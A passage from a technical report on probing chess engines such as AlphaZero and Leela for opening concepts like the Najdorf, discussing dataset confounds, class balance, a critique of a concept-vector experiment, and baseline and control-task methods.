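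Even this careful design left some shortcuts. As a control, Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way, which preserves the information on the board but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. They subtracted the probes' accuracy on these scrambled boards from their accuracy on the real ones. Two patterns involving "ladders" (sequences of forced moves along an edge) scored low because probes could easily detect them in the control as well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns, being at the edge of the board, have so few possible configurations that a probe can learn them all.

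This method would be harder to use in chess. Hex has no captures and the pieces never move, so scattering them usually gives a realistic board. Scattering the pawns of a Najdorf would mostly produce boards that no game would reach, and the probe could learn to separate realistic positions from unrealistic ones. For openings, near misses from real games are a better way to keep the rest of the board similar between positive and negative examples. Lovering and colleagues also point out that neither generated boards nor human games match the positions an AlphaZero network encounters in self-play.

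### Which player is to move

White is always to move right after 5...a6, but in only about half of randomly sampled positions. If a researcher uses equal numbers of these as positive and negative examples, a probe can get every positive and about half the negatives right just by checking whose turn it is. Its accuracy would be about 75% even if it ignored where the pieces are.

The side to move also matters because AlphaZero's input always shows the board from that side's perspective. McGrath and colleagues explain that the board is flipped both horizontally and vertically when Black is to move. After 5...a6, for example, Black's a-pawn appears on a6 in the plane for the opponent's pawns, but after White's next move it appears on h3 in the plane for the player's own pawns.

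That location can also hold a different pawn. If White has played h3, a popular move against the Najdorf, White's h-pawn appears on h3 in the same plane whenever it is White's turn. So no single weight in a linear probe on the raw input can represent "Black has a pawn on a6". A deeper layer of the network may have corrected for this, but mixing both sides to move in the dataset makes the probe's task harder for reasons unrelated to openings.

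The simplest remedy is to use only positions with White to move in both classes, which removes the problem but halves the data. Alternatively, the researcher can train a separate probe for each side to move, or include both in equal proportions among the positives and the negatives. Comparing these versions would also be informative, because a network with a single representation of the Najdorf might be expected to use it on both players' turns.

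Studies of other concepts often define them relative to the player to move. Jiao and colleagues use separate labels for "my knight is pinned" and "my opponent's knight is pinned". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* converts Stockfish's concept values to the moving player's point of view, both before and after the move. For sequences of positions, Schut and colleagues use every second position for concepts that concern one player and every position for concepts that concern both.

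Openings don't fit this scheme well. Black chooses the Najdorf, but both players are in it, and the name stays the same after each move. Labels such as "my Najdorf" and "my opponent's Najdorf" would be easy to assign, but they would split one human concept into two.

### Duplicates and positions from the same game

Duplicate positions are a much bigger problem in openings than in later stages of the game. Suppose 2% of McGrath and colleagues' 100,000 games were Najdorfs. The position after 5...a6 would then appear in most of those 2,000 games. If the researcher split the copies randomly between the training and test sets, the probe would be tested largely on a position it had been trained on.

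McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the positions' FEN strings. Because a full FEN string includes move counters, the same position can have two strings. Black can reach the Najdorf by playing 4...a6 and then 5...Nf6 instead of 4...Nf6 and then 5...a6:

- After 5...a6: `rnbqkb1r/1p2pppp/p2p1n2/8/3NP3/2N5/PPP2PPP/R1BQKB1R w KQkq - 0 6`
- After 5...Nf6: `rnbqkb1r/1p2pppp/p2p1n2/8/3NP3/2N5/PPP2PPP/R1BQKB1R w KQkq - 2 6`

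The two strings differ only in the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, but a program that compares full strings would keep both. Comparing only the first four fields (pieces, side to move, castling rights and en passant square) identifies the duplicate.

Removing duplicates also changes what the score measures, because a main-line position that players have reached a thousand times counts the same as a sideline that occurred once. The score is then a better test of whether the probe recognises a wide range of Najdorfs, but it may not reflect how often the probe would be right on positions from actual games.

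Even without duplicates, positions from the same game can be very similar. One ply usually changes only one piece, and the opening label generally stays the same. McGrath and colleagues report that AlphaZero's training used at most 30 positions per game on average, because successive positions are strongly correlated and including all of them could increase overfitting.

McGrath and colleagues, though, drew the training, validation and test sets for their probes at random from the pool of unique positions, so one game could contribute to more than one set. This overlap probably had little effect for many of their concepts. If a game lasts about 80 plies, 100,000 games contain around 8 million positions before deduplication, and a training set of 100,000 positions uses roughly one per game. A test position would often come from the same game as a training position, but usually from a point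 many moves away.

A Najdorf dataset would be much denser, with 15 positions from each of 2,000 games giving up to 30,000 positives. If a random 80% of these positions went into the training set, the chance that it contained at least one of the positions one ply before and after a typical test position would be 1 − 0.2² = 96%. The probe could then do well by memorising features of particular games, such as an early h-pawn advance that has nothing to do with the Najdorf in general.

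Splitting by game prevents this, because all 15 positions go into the same set. The researcher should still remove duplicates across the whole dataset, since two games can follow the same opening theory for 20 plies. A stricter split would hold out a whole variation, for example by training the probe on Najdorfs with 6.Be2 and 6.Be3 and testing it on those with 6.Bg5. To pass this test, the probe would have to rely on features that these lines share. The negatives should be split in a similar way, or the probe may have memorised the particular Dragon games in the test set.

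### Balanced classes and rare openings

Most positions are not Najdorfs. If only 1% are, a probe that always predicts "not a Najdorf" is 99% accurate. Researchers usually avoid this problem by balancing the classes. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples for every yes-or-no concept, which limited the data available for rare concepts. Their training sets for these yes-or-no concepts ranged from 50,363 to 100,000 positions. For concepts with continuous values, they used 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 each for validation and testing.

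Jiao and colleagues collected up to 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each of 172 concepts, then cut the larger class to the size of the smaller one. They shuffled the positions and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. If the Najdorf appeared in 1% of positions, finding 5,000 examples would mean searching about 500,000 positions.

Datasets with expert labels are often much smaller. Lomasov and colleagues used six non-overlapping themes from the Strategic Test Suite, each with 100 positions. They used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Each linear probe therefore had 1,024 weights but only about 80 positive positions to train on. Even with a penalty on large weights, a few unusual positions can affect the trained probe.

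Balancing is useful for training, but it hides how a probe would perform when Najdorfs are rare. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 99% of Najdorfs (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99% of other positions (its specificity). On a balanced test set, 99% of the positions it calls Najdorfs really are Najdorfs. This figure is called its precision. Now apply the same probe to 10,000 ordinary positions, of which 1% are Najdorfs:

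- Of the 100 Najdorfs, it finds 99.
- Of the 9,900 other positions, it wrongly calls 99 Najdorfs.

It has made 198 positive calls, and only half of them are right. In general, if p is the proportion of positions that are Najdorfs,

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

With p = 0.01, this is 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 50%. The probe tells the classes apart as well as before, but negatives now outnumber positives 99 to 1, so false alarms are as common as correct detections. This matters for anyone who wants to use the probe to search a database for Najdorfs, or to claim that the model is "thinking of" the Najdorf whenever the probe responds.

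The average can also hide which positions cause the false alarms. Suppose 99 of the 9,900 other positions are Dragons. A probe that called every Dragon a Najdorf but raised no other false alarms would have a specificity of 99% overall and zero on the Dragons alone.

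## What did the AlphaZero opening experiment measure?

The closest published experiment to a probe for named openings is a small part of the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues. They ran AlphaZero's search from starting positions in named openings and looked for a direction in its activations that separates the continuation the search chose from worse ones. The directions they found did this almost perfectly on held-out data. But both continuations in each comparison come from the same opening, so the scores don't show whether AlphaZero distinguishes one opening from another.

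Schut and colleagues used the opening experiment to check their preprint's method. Before searching for concepts without human labels, they tested whether the same kind of optimisation gave sensible results for concepts that people already know.

### From an opening to pairs of continuations

Schut and colleagues chose twelve named openings and took their positions from the Lichess list. They also made a separate dataset for each ECO code within an opening. The French covers 20 codes, so it would have one vector for the whole opening and 20 more for its individual lines.

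The opening's name only determines where the search starts. AlphaZero's search then supplies the positive and negative examples. For each legal move a in a position s, the search stores three numbers: the prior P(s,a), which is the network's first guess at how promising the move is; the number of visits N(s,a), which counts how often the search has explored the move; and the mean value Q(s,a) of the positions it has found below that move. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

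Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits to s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where c controls how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains for Leela's version of this search, the engine finally plays the most visited move. A rollout is a path through the resulting tree of moves and replies.

The table shows what this might look like after 100 visits to the Najdorf starting position, with invented numbers and c = 2.

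| White's move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Priority for next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.Be3 | 0.30 | 36 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 6.Be2 | 0.28 | 34 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 6.b4 | 0.03 | 4 | −0.15 | −0.03 |

The chosen rollout would begin with 6.Be3. To find an inferior rollout for comparison, Schut and colleagues used thresholds of 0.20 for the gap in value and 10% for the gap in visits. The move 6.b4 meets both, with a value gap of 0.27 and 32 fewer visits, while 6.Be2 meets neither. If values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, a gap of 0.20 equals a tenth of a point per game, where a win scores one point and a draw half.

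The thresholds are meant to remove pairs in which AlphaZero's preference is close to arbitrary. In openings, however, they also tend to remove the choices that interest players most. Players have written books about whether White should play 6.Be3 or 6.Be2 against the Najdorf, but two moves that AlphaZero rates almost equally would rarely form a pair. The inferior rollouts are more likely to begin with moves that a strong player would reject.

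### Fitting the vector

For one chosen and one inferior rollout, the optimisation problem is:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every depth t ≤ T

The symbols have the following meanings:

- v is the concept vector, with one weight for each activation in the layer.
- ‖v‖₁ is its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights.
- t is the depth, the number of plies played since the starting position, and T is the greatest depth in the rollout.
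- zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the layer's activations for the positions at depth t in the chosen and inferior rollouts.
- The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching activation and adding up the results.

The constraint requires the position in the chosen rollout to score at least as high on v as the position at the same depth in the inferior rollout. Each pair of rollouts gives up to T constraints, and the fit for an opening combines constraints from many starting positions. Minimising the L1 norm keeps most weights at zero.

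Unlike the French Defence probe at the start of this report, this vector has no constant or threshold, so it can rank two positions by score but can't classify a single position.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the research, describes how to get more constraints from one starting position. Some inferior rollouts leave the chosen line at its first move, and others follow it for a while before leaving. The latest departure comes about five plies before the end, so that no inferior rollout is very short. With T = 10 and departures from each of the first five positions, one start would yield 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 comparisons. Many would be very similar, because successive positions in a rollout differ by only one move.

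Schut and colleagues also consider plans that avoid something. If AlphaZero chooses a line because it prevents an attack, the concept "attack" should be weaker in the chosen rollout, so they reverse the inequality.

#### The missing margin

As printed, the problem has a trivial solution in which every weight in v is zero. Both sides of every constraint are then zero, so every constraint holds, and the L1 norm is also zero, its smallest possible value. An exact solver would therefore return the zero vector for every opening and every other concept.

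The standard remedy is to require a margin:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ + 1

The zero vector fails this constraint, since 0 is less than 1. The size of the margin doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere, because doubling it doubles every weight and leaves the direction of v unchanged.

Neither the preprint nor the main text of the journal version states a margin. The journal version also gives a simpler constraint for concepts that are visible in a single position, v · z ≥ 0 for each position that has the concept, which the zero vector also satisfies. The actual program must have differed from the printed formula, because the zero vector would have satisfied every constraint for every concept, yet several of the reported scores are well below 1.00. Schut's 2025 doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, includes the chess research and has an appendix on tuning a parameter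 called beta for this optimisation. That appendix may contain the missing term, which could be a margin or something else.

### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first happens to be a perfect detector of the Najdorf, with the value 3 in every Najdorf position and 0 in every French position. The second rises when the player who started the search has developed pieces well. Suppose also that the rollouts from the Najdorf start are two plies deep and the activations are as follows:

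| Position | Activations | Score on v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Najdorf, chosen, depth 1 | 3, 2 | 2 |
| Najdorf, inferior, depth 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Najdorf, chosen, depth 2 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| Najdorf, inferior, depth 2 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| French, chosen, depth 1 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| French, inferior, depth 1 | 0, 4 | 4 |

The fit uses only the four Najdorf rows. At depth 1, the chosen position minus the inferior one is (3, 2) − (3, 1) = (0, 1). At depth 2, it is (3, 4) − (3, 3) = (0, 1) again. With v = (v₁, v₂) and a margin of 1, both constraints become

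0 · v₁ + 1 · v₂ ≥ 1,

so v₂ has to be at least 1 and v₁ can be anything. The vector (2, 1) satisfies the constraints with an L1 norm of 3, and (0, 1) satisfies them with a norm of 1. The optimisation therefore picks (0, 1).

This vector would get a perfect score because it ranks both Najdorf pairs correctly, but it gives no weight to the one activation that identifies the Najdorf. It also ranks the French pair correctly, although the fit included no French positions. It gives both French positions a higher score than the first chosen Najdorf position, so it would be bad at finding Najdorfs.

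The example is simplified, but the method generally drops activations like the first one. If an activation has the same value in both rollouts, it cancels when one side of the constraint is subtracted from the other. Its weight then can't help satisfy any constraint, so minimising the L1 norm sets it to zero. In the early plies after a Najdorf start, Black's pawns on a6 and d6 will usually be in place in both rollouts. For several plies, AlphaZero's input also includes earlier positions from the opening, which are the same in both. The method therefore tends to discard the information that a probe for the opening's name would need.

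### The scores

Schut and colleagues scored each vector by the share of held-out constraints that it satisfied. They report results for four layers of AlphaZero, numbered 19, 20, 21 and 23:

| Concepts | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Named openings as a whole | 1.00 in all four layers |
| Individual lines within the openings | 0.99 in all four layers |
| Presence of a particular piece | 0.99 or less |
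| Strategic Test Suite themes | about 0.92 |
| Terms from Stockfish's evaluation | about 0.76 |

A random direction would get about half of the comparisons right, so these scores are high. They don't show that AlphaZero represents openings more clearly than king safety, because the comparisons differ. The vector for a Stockfish term has to rank two unrelated positions, one of which may have scored just below the cutoff. The vector for an opening has to rank two continuations from the same start, which the researchers selected because AlphaZero's search clearly prefers one of them.

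Ties could also raise the scores. The printed constraint uses ≥, so a tie between two positions satisfies it. AlphaZero's layers replace negative numbers with zero, and a sparse vector uses only a few activations. If those activations are all zero in both positions, the constraint holds even though the vector doesn't distinguish the positions. Counting only strict inequalities would exclude these ties.

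The journal version leaves the opening experiment out of its main text and refers readers to the supplement for the method's validation. The preprint is therefore the main source for the scores, and its details are not entirely consistent.

#### Twelve openings or nine?

The text lists twelve openings and gives individual results for eight of them, plus the Sicilian, which is not on the list. The four without individual results are the Ruy Lopez, the King's Indian, the Queen's Gambit Accepted and the Queen's Gambit Declined.

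This could be an oversight, and it probably makes little difference to the overall result. If the average of 1.00 covers all twelve listed openings, the four missing ones must have scored well too. An average that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so the twelve scores add up to at least 11.94. Even if the other eight were perfect, the missing four would have to average at least 0.985. But if the average covers only the nine openings with separate results, it leaves out the Ruy Lopez and the Queen's Gambit, which are among the most popular openings in chess.

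The preprint's main description splits the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but its appendix on openings gives 90% and 10%. The difference matters most for individual lines, because the Lichess list has only about seven entries per code. If each entry supplied one starting position, a typical line would have about 1.4 test positions with the first split and 0.7 with the second. A score of 0.99 for a single line could then depend on many comparisons that all come from one or two starting positions.

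#### Are the test positions new?

Starting positions within one opening can be closely related, because many entries in the Lichess list continue others. For example, the list contains both the Najdorf and its English Attack, which begins with 6.Be3.

Suppose the Najdorf is in the training set and the English Attack is in the test set. If AlphaZero prefers 6.Be3, its chosen rollout from the Najdorf passes through the starting position of the English Attack and may continue with the same moves as the test rollout. If so, most of the "held-out" positions would have been used to fit the vector. Splitting the data by starting position doesn't prevent this, so a stricter test would also remove any test position that occurs in a training rollout.

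The size of the layers affects how much such overlap could help. Schut and colleagues report that layers 19 and 23 have 16,384 activations each. If an opening has 20 codes with seven starts each, an 80% training set contains 112 starts, which give 4,480 constraints at 40 comparisons per start. A vector with 16,384 adjustable weights can always satisfy 4,480 constraints if the differences between the paired positions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It could do so even if someone swapped the labels "chosen" and "inferior" at random. Success on the training data therefore means very little in these layers, and the evidence has to come from test positions that are really new.

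Memorisation is a less likely explanation for layers 20 and 21, which have only 64 and 256 activations. A vector with 64 weights can't fit thousands of arbitrary constraints, so its high score suggests that the pairs have something systematic in common, which may or may not be related to the opening.

### What the vectors may have detected

Schut and colleagues had a good reason to compare continuations, because they were looking for concepts that motivate plans, and they argue that an opening shapes the plans that follow it. For example, if AlphaZero's preferred lines from many French positions include Black's usual ...c5 and the inferior lines don't, a vector could capture that difference. It would then represent an opening concept in the looser sense players use when they talk about "French positions", even if it couldn't be used to identify the opening.

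The scores are compatible with this explanation, but also with simpler ones that don't involve a particular opening. An inferior line may lose a pawn, leave the king exposed or waste time, all of which are bad in nearly every opening. A direction that detects these flaws would score well on all twelve datasets.

AlphaZero's own evaluation is an obvious candidate. The sizes of layers 20 and 21 match those of AlphaZero's value head, the part of the network that estimates who will win. The value head's final step is a weighted sum of the 256 activations in layer 21, so this layer contains a direction that ranks positions by AlphaZero's estimate of how good they are for the player to move. Since the thresholds select inferior rollouts partly for their lower value, that direction should rank many pairs correctly without any information about the opening.

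A vector that copied the value head would get about half the depths wrong if the dataset includes both players' turns. AlphaZero evaluates a position from the point of view of the player to move, so after White's mistake the value is lower when White is to move and higher when Black is. This doesn't happen if the dataset includes only every second ply, as Schut and colleagues recommend for concepts that concern one player.

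A similar difficulty arises when an inferior rollout leaves the chosen line at Black's move. The mistake is then Black's, and the resulting position is better for White than the one in the chosen line, so a direction for "White is doing well" cannot rank the chosen line higher in every pair. A direction for "neither player has made a mistake" could, and it might still be the same for all openings. Which explanation is plausible depends on which player is to move and which player makes the mistakes in the opening datasets.

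#### A harder version of the task in Leela

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied the same comparison of chosen and inferior lines to Leela. The positions came from about 20,000 games between chess engines, and all were at least 20 plies into the game and past the preset opening moves. Poupart sampled a good continuation and several worse ones for each position, then trained a sparse autoencoder to separate features that the continuations share from features that differ between them.

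A linear probe on all these features then classified positions as coming from a good or a worse continuation. It reached an F1 score of 0.578 on new positions. F1 combines precision with the share of positive examples that the probe finds, and random guessing would give about 0.5 with balanced classes. The features meant to capture the differences between continuations reached 0.566 by themselves. Those meant to capture only what the continuations share still reached 0.537, so the two kinds of feature were far from cleanly separated.

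Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast with 1.00. Poupart's autoencoder processed the 256 activations for one square of the board at a time, so the probe had much less information about each position. Poupart sampled the worse continuations from all moves except the best one, with no minimum gap in value, so many of them may have been nearly as good. The probe also had to classify each example by itself, while the opening vectors only had to rank two positions at the same depth.

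The two-activation example shows that ranking can be much easier than classification. The vector (0, 1) ranks both Najdorf pairs correctly, but the chosen position at depth 1 scores 2 and the inferior position at depth 2 scores 3, so no threshold separates the chosen positions from the inferior ones. A vector can therefore score 1.00 at ranking and still classify poorly, even for the task it was fitted to.

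### Applying each vector to the other openings

The most informative addition would need no new searches or vectors. A researcher could take the vector for the Ruy Lopez and score it on the held-out pairs from the King's Indian, the Caro-Kann and so on. Scoring all twelve vectors on all twelve openings would give a table of 144 scores. Twelve would be for a vector on its own opening, as in the preprint, and the other 132 would be for a vector on a different opening.

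If the Ruy Lopez vector ranks 99% of the King's Indian pairs correctly, it has probably captured something about good play in general. If its score falls to around 50%, it detects something useful in the Ruy Lopez but not in the King's Indian. A score well below 50% would be the most interesting result, because it would mean the vector points toward AlphaZero's preferred lines in the Ruy Lopez but toward its inferior lines in the King's Indian.

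A drop in the score wouldn't by itself show that the opening's name matters, because a vector fitted to a small group of related positions may fail on any others. One control could divide the starting positions into twelve random groups, each with a mixture of openings, and fit a vector to each group. If these vectors do as well on held-out pairs as the vectors fitted to named openings, grouping the positions by name has added nothing. Another control could fit two vectors to different variations of the same opening, such as the Winawer and the Tarrasch in the French. If each fails on the other's pairs as badly as it fails on the Ruy Lopez, the vectors have captured particular variations rather than the French.

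At best, these tests would show that AlphaZero's preferred plans depend on the opening. To test whether a vector also identifies the opening, a researcher would have to compare its scores on positions from different openings, at the same depth and with the same player to move. A Ruy Lopez vector should then score Ruy Lopez positions higher than French ones. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because the fitting procedure may have dropped relevant activations that AlphaZero does compute.

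A direct test has to change the negative examples. Instead of an inferior continuation from the same start, each pair would contain a position from another opening:

v · z(Najdorf) ≥ v · z(French) + 1

The pawn on a6 no longer cancels out here, so the vector can depend on it. The constraint therefore tests the opening's name, but a vector can also satisfy it by encoding just the location of one or two pawns.

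## Could a probe name the opening from the board alone?

A probe could name the opening from the board alone if the name belongs to one exact position. A linear probe on the raw board can pick out any single position from all others without a chess model, so a perfect score on such a label is no evidence about AlphaZero or Leela. Most opening labels cover many positions, and for those the answer depends on which positions they are and on what the model receives besides the board.

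### One exact position

The board can be written as 768 bits, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece (six types in two colours) on each of the 64 squares. A bit is 1 if that piece stands on that square and 0 otherwise. For a target position with k pieces, the k bits that are 1 in the target get a weight of +1, and all the others get −1.

A position's score is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the number of its pieces that match the target and *b* is the number that don't. If the target has *k* pieces, *a* is at most *k*, so a position scores *k* only if *a* = *k* and *b* = 0, which makes it the target itself. Every other position scores *k* − 1 or less, so a threshold of *k* − ½ separates the target from every other possible board.

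The Najdorf position after 5...a6 has 30 pieces, so its threshold is 29.5:

| Position | Matching pieces | Other pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najdorf after 5...a6 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| One ply earlier, after 5.Nc3 | 29 | 1 | 28 |
| Dragon after 5...g6 | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Starting position | 24 | 8 | 16 |

The proof works for any list of bits, so it still holds if the input also includes bits for the side to move, castling rights and en passant.

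A probe that reads only the board can identify openings that players could define with a checklist of pawns. It can add a point for each required pawn, such as black pawns on a6 and d6, and deduct a point for each forbidden one, such as a white pawn on the d-file, so that only positions meeting every condition get the highest score. Players often recognise openings by such checklists, which makes openings an awkward concept to probe for.

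### Several positions under one name

A linear probe can fail on a label that covers only two positions. Four positions can arise when each side opens by moving its e- or d-pawn two squares. Let p be the probe's total weight on White's pieces after 1.e4, and q the total after 1.d4. Let r and s be the totals for Black's pieces after 1...e5 and 1...d5, respectively.

| Moves | ECO code | Score |
|---|---|---|
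| 1.e4 e5 | C20 | p + r |
| 1.d4 d5 | D00 | q + s |
| 1.e4 d5 | B01 | p + s |
| 1.d4 e5 | A40 | q + r |

Suppose the label is "volume C or D". The probe has to score each of the first two positions above its threshold and each of the last two below it, so the first two scores must add up to more than the last two. But both pairs add up to p + q + r + s, so no weights work, even though a linear probe could pick out each of the four positions separately.

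A linear probe can separate two finite sets of positions if and only if no weighted average of the positives equals a weighted average of the negatives. Here, the two averages are equal, since both have half a white pawn on e4, half a black pawn on e5, and so on.

"Volume C or D" is not the name of an opening, but named openings also group dissimilar positions. In the French, 3.e5 locks the centre, while 3.exd5 exd5 leaves neither side with an e-pawn. A probe for the French has to accept both structures while rejecting other openings that share features with one of them. A linear probe on the raw board might do this by using the positions of other pieces, but we would have to train one to find out.

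Any probe on the board alone, linear or not, can fail when opening labels are inherited from earlier moves, because two games can transpose into the same position and keep different names. Some of the concepts McGrath and colleagues probed for in AlphaZero have the same difficulty. One is whether the next move in the game captured a piece on a particular square, which the board doesn't always determine because two players can choose different moves in the same position.

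### Models that receive more than the board

Up to the seventh ply, AlphaZero's input includes every earlier position in the game, so it shows the complete order of moves. For example, Black can reach the same Queen's Gambit Declined position after six plies by starting with either 1...d5 or 1...Nf6. A linear probe on this input can still tell the two move orders apart with a single weight, on whether Black had a pawn on d5 four plies ago.

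The clue disappears later in the game. The Caro-Kann and Nimzo-Indian games described earlier share their positions from the 13th ply on. At the 15th ply, AlphaZero's inputs for the two games still differ, because only the Nimzo-Indian had a white pawn on e3 seven plies earlier. If both games continue with the same moves, their inputs become identical at the 20th ply, when all eight positions in them match.

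McGrath and colleagues report that the earlier positions improve AlphaZero's play only marginally, but they could still make a large difference to an opening probe. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) point out in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* that a network that receives earlier positions might make different predictions for the same position depending on how it arose. A researcher can test this for openings by giving AlphaZero the same position with two different histories. If the probe's output changes with the history, the probe is detecting the order of moves.

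In Chess-GPT's input, the opening comes first. A game in the French begins with the characters "1.e4 e6", so a probe on the raw text needs to check only the third, fourth, sixth and seventh characters. Piece locations are much harder to get from the text, and Karvonen notes that the board isn't a linear function of this input. A name based on the order of moves therefore takes almost no computation, while a name based on the resulting position requires the model to compute where the pieces are.

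The extra input doesn't help with the label "volume C or D". In AlphaZero's history, each pair has one game that began with 1.e4 and one that began with 1.d4, so the sums are still equal. The same argument applies to the four texts, because they differ only in their third and sixth characters, each of which is an e or a d.

### What a network can add

One small nonlinear step makes that label easy to decode. Suppose a network computes two activations, where e4, d4, e5 and d5 stand for the bits for pawns on those squares:

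h₁ = max(0, e4 + e5 − 1) and h₂ = max(0, d4 + d5 − 1)

After 1.e4 e5, h₁ is 1, and after 1.d4 d5, h₂ is 1. In the other two positions, both are 0. A linear probe can now add h₁ and h₂ and output "C or D" if the sum is above ½.

This step adds no information about the position, a limit that McGrath and colleagues express with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. For a label c, an input x and activations z that depend only on x, it states that

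I(c; x) ≥ I(c; z),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A layer can lose information about the label but can't create any. It can, however, make information accessible to an observer with limited abilities, such as a linear probe. In the 2022 journal version of their study, McGrath and colleagues call this predictive V-information, and for linear observers it is proportional to the r² of the best linear prediction.

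An opening probe therefore has to show that the network made the label easier to decode. Four controls test simpler explanations for a high score:

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Input baseline | The probe gets the raw input instead of activations | The label was already easy to decode |
| Untrained network | The network has random weights | Mixing the input at random makes the label decodable |
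| Random labels | Each position gets its label by chance | Duplicates or luck produced the score |
| Control task | Each variation gets its label by chance | The probe memorised labels for individual variations |

An untrained network can help a probe because it computes thousands of random combinations of the input, some of which are useful. The probe also gets more numbers from a layer than from the input, since AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers per position and each layer has 16,384. Karvonen used an untrained network as a control when probing Chess-GPT for player skill. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained one.

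### Baselines in the AlphaZero study

McGrath and colleagues used the first three controls. They probed for 93 values from Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts that they programmed themselves, none of which is an opening. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on the input and on each of AlphaZero's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved between step 0 and step 1,000,000 of its training. The probe's weights w and constant b minimise

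mean squared error + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|,

where ‖w‖₁ is again the L1 norm and a larger λ pushes more weights to zero. For concepts with continuous values, the score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean).

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

A plot of these scores by layer and training step includes two of the baselines, because layer 0 is the input and step 0 is the untrained network. For many concepts, the scores are low at both baselines and stay low throughout the network until about step 32,000. After that, they rise quickly over the early layers and usually level off by layer 10. A second training run gave very similar results.

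Not every concept followed this pattern:

| Concept | Where a linear probe could decode it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall evaluation | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from step 64,000 on |
| One side's material, by simple piece values | Everywhere, including the input and the untrained network |
| Difference in material between the sides | Only after training, and better in deeper layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Increasingly well all the way through the network |
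| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Pawns on the same colour of square as a side's only bishop | Poorly even in the best layer |

The steady rise for mate threats is partly due to AlphaZero's design. Each of its convolutions combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop with a king on the other side of the board. The decline for threats and imbalance suggests that the network uses this information in intermediate calculations and then discards it or encodes it nonlinearly. A probe's accuracy at naming openings might decline in the same way. The probe could then do better on the raw board than on the last layer, even if AlphaZero had used the relevant pawn structure in the layers between.

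The difference in material shows that an input baseline can be too low. This difference is the total value of your pieces minus the total value of your opponent's, so it is exactly linear in the raw input. Yet the probe couldn't predict it well from the input. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which limits how many inputs the probe can use. A full count needs weights for hundreds of combinations of piece and square, while a trained network can summarise the result in a few activations.

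For an opening, the same penalty could make the network appear to have computed something that a less restricted probe could read directly from the board. A researcher should therefore tune λ separately for the raw input and include a baseline with little or no penalty. AlphaZero's input also rotates the board when Black is to move. This can lower the baseline too, so a later layer might help an opening probe just by undoing the rotation.

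AlphaZero isn't public, but Hammersborg and Strümke repeated part of the study on Leela networks with almost the same architecture. They probed 12 versions from different stages of training for eight concepts, such as mate threats and doubled pawns, plus a set of random labels, and got results very similar to AlphaZero's. Anyone can download these networks, including the early versions, so researchers could run a properly controlled opening probe without access to AlphaZero.

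A probe needs an input baseline even if its accuracy is steady across rating settings. Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2, which receives the position and both players' ratings, for 172 concepts such as control of particular squares. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 rating settings was only 0.57 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rating setting doesn't erase the information. But if a label were easy to decode from the board alone, accuracy would probably also stay high at every setting, whether or not Maia-2 had computed anything relevant.

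### Random labels and control tasks

McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, and the scores were zero everywhere. This control is easy to pass, because even a probe that memorises every random number in its training set can't predict new ones for the test positions.

Random labels are more useful for finding flaws in a dataset. If a researcher assigns a random label to each game and gives it to every position in that game, a score above chance means the probe is recognising games in its training data. Splitting the data by game should bring the score back to chance.

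Repeating the test many times also shows how far luck can move a score. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a 2026 study of language models, shuffled the labels 999 times for each comparison and reported the results as AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The shuffled labels gave an average of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.61, so a score of 0.60 with the real labels would have been unconvincing in that experiment.

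Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing probes on random labels that they can learn. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising the words and memorising their tags. They call the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity.

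A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words.

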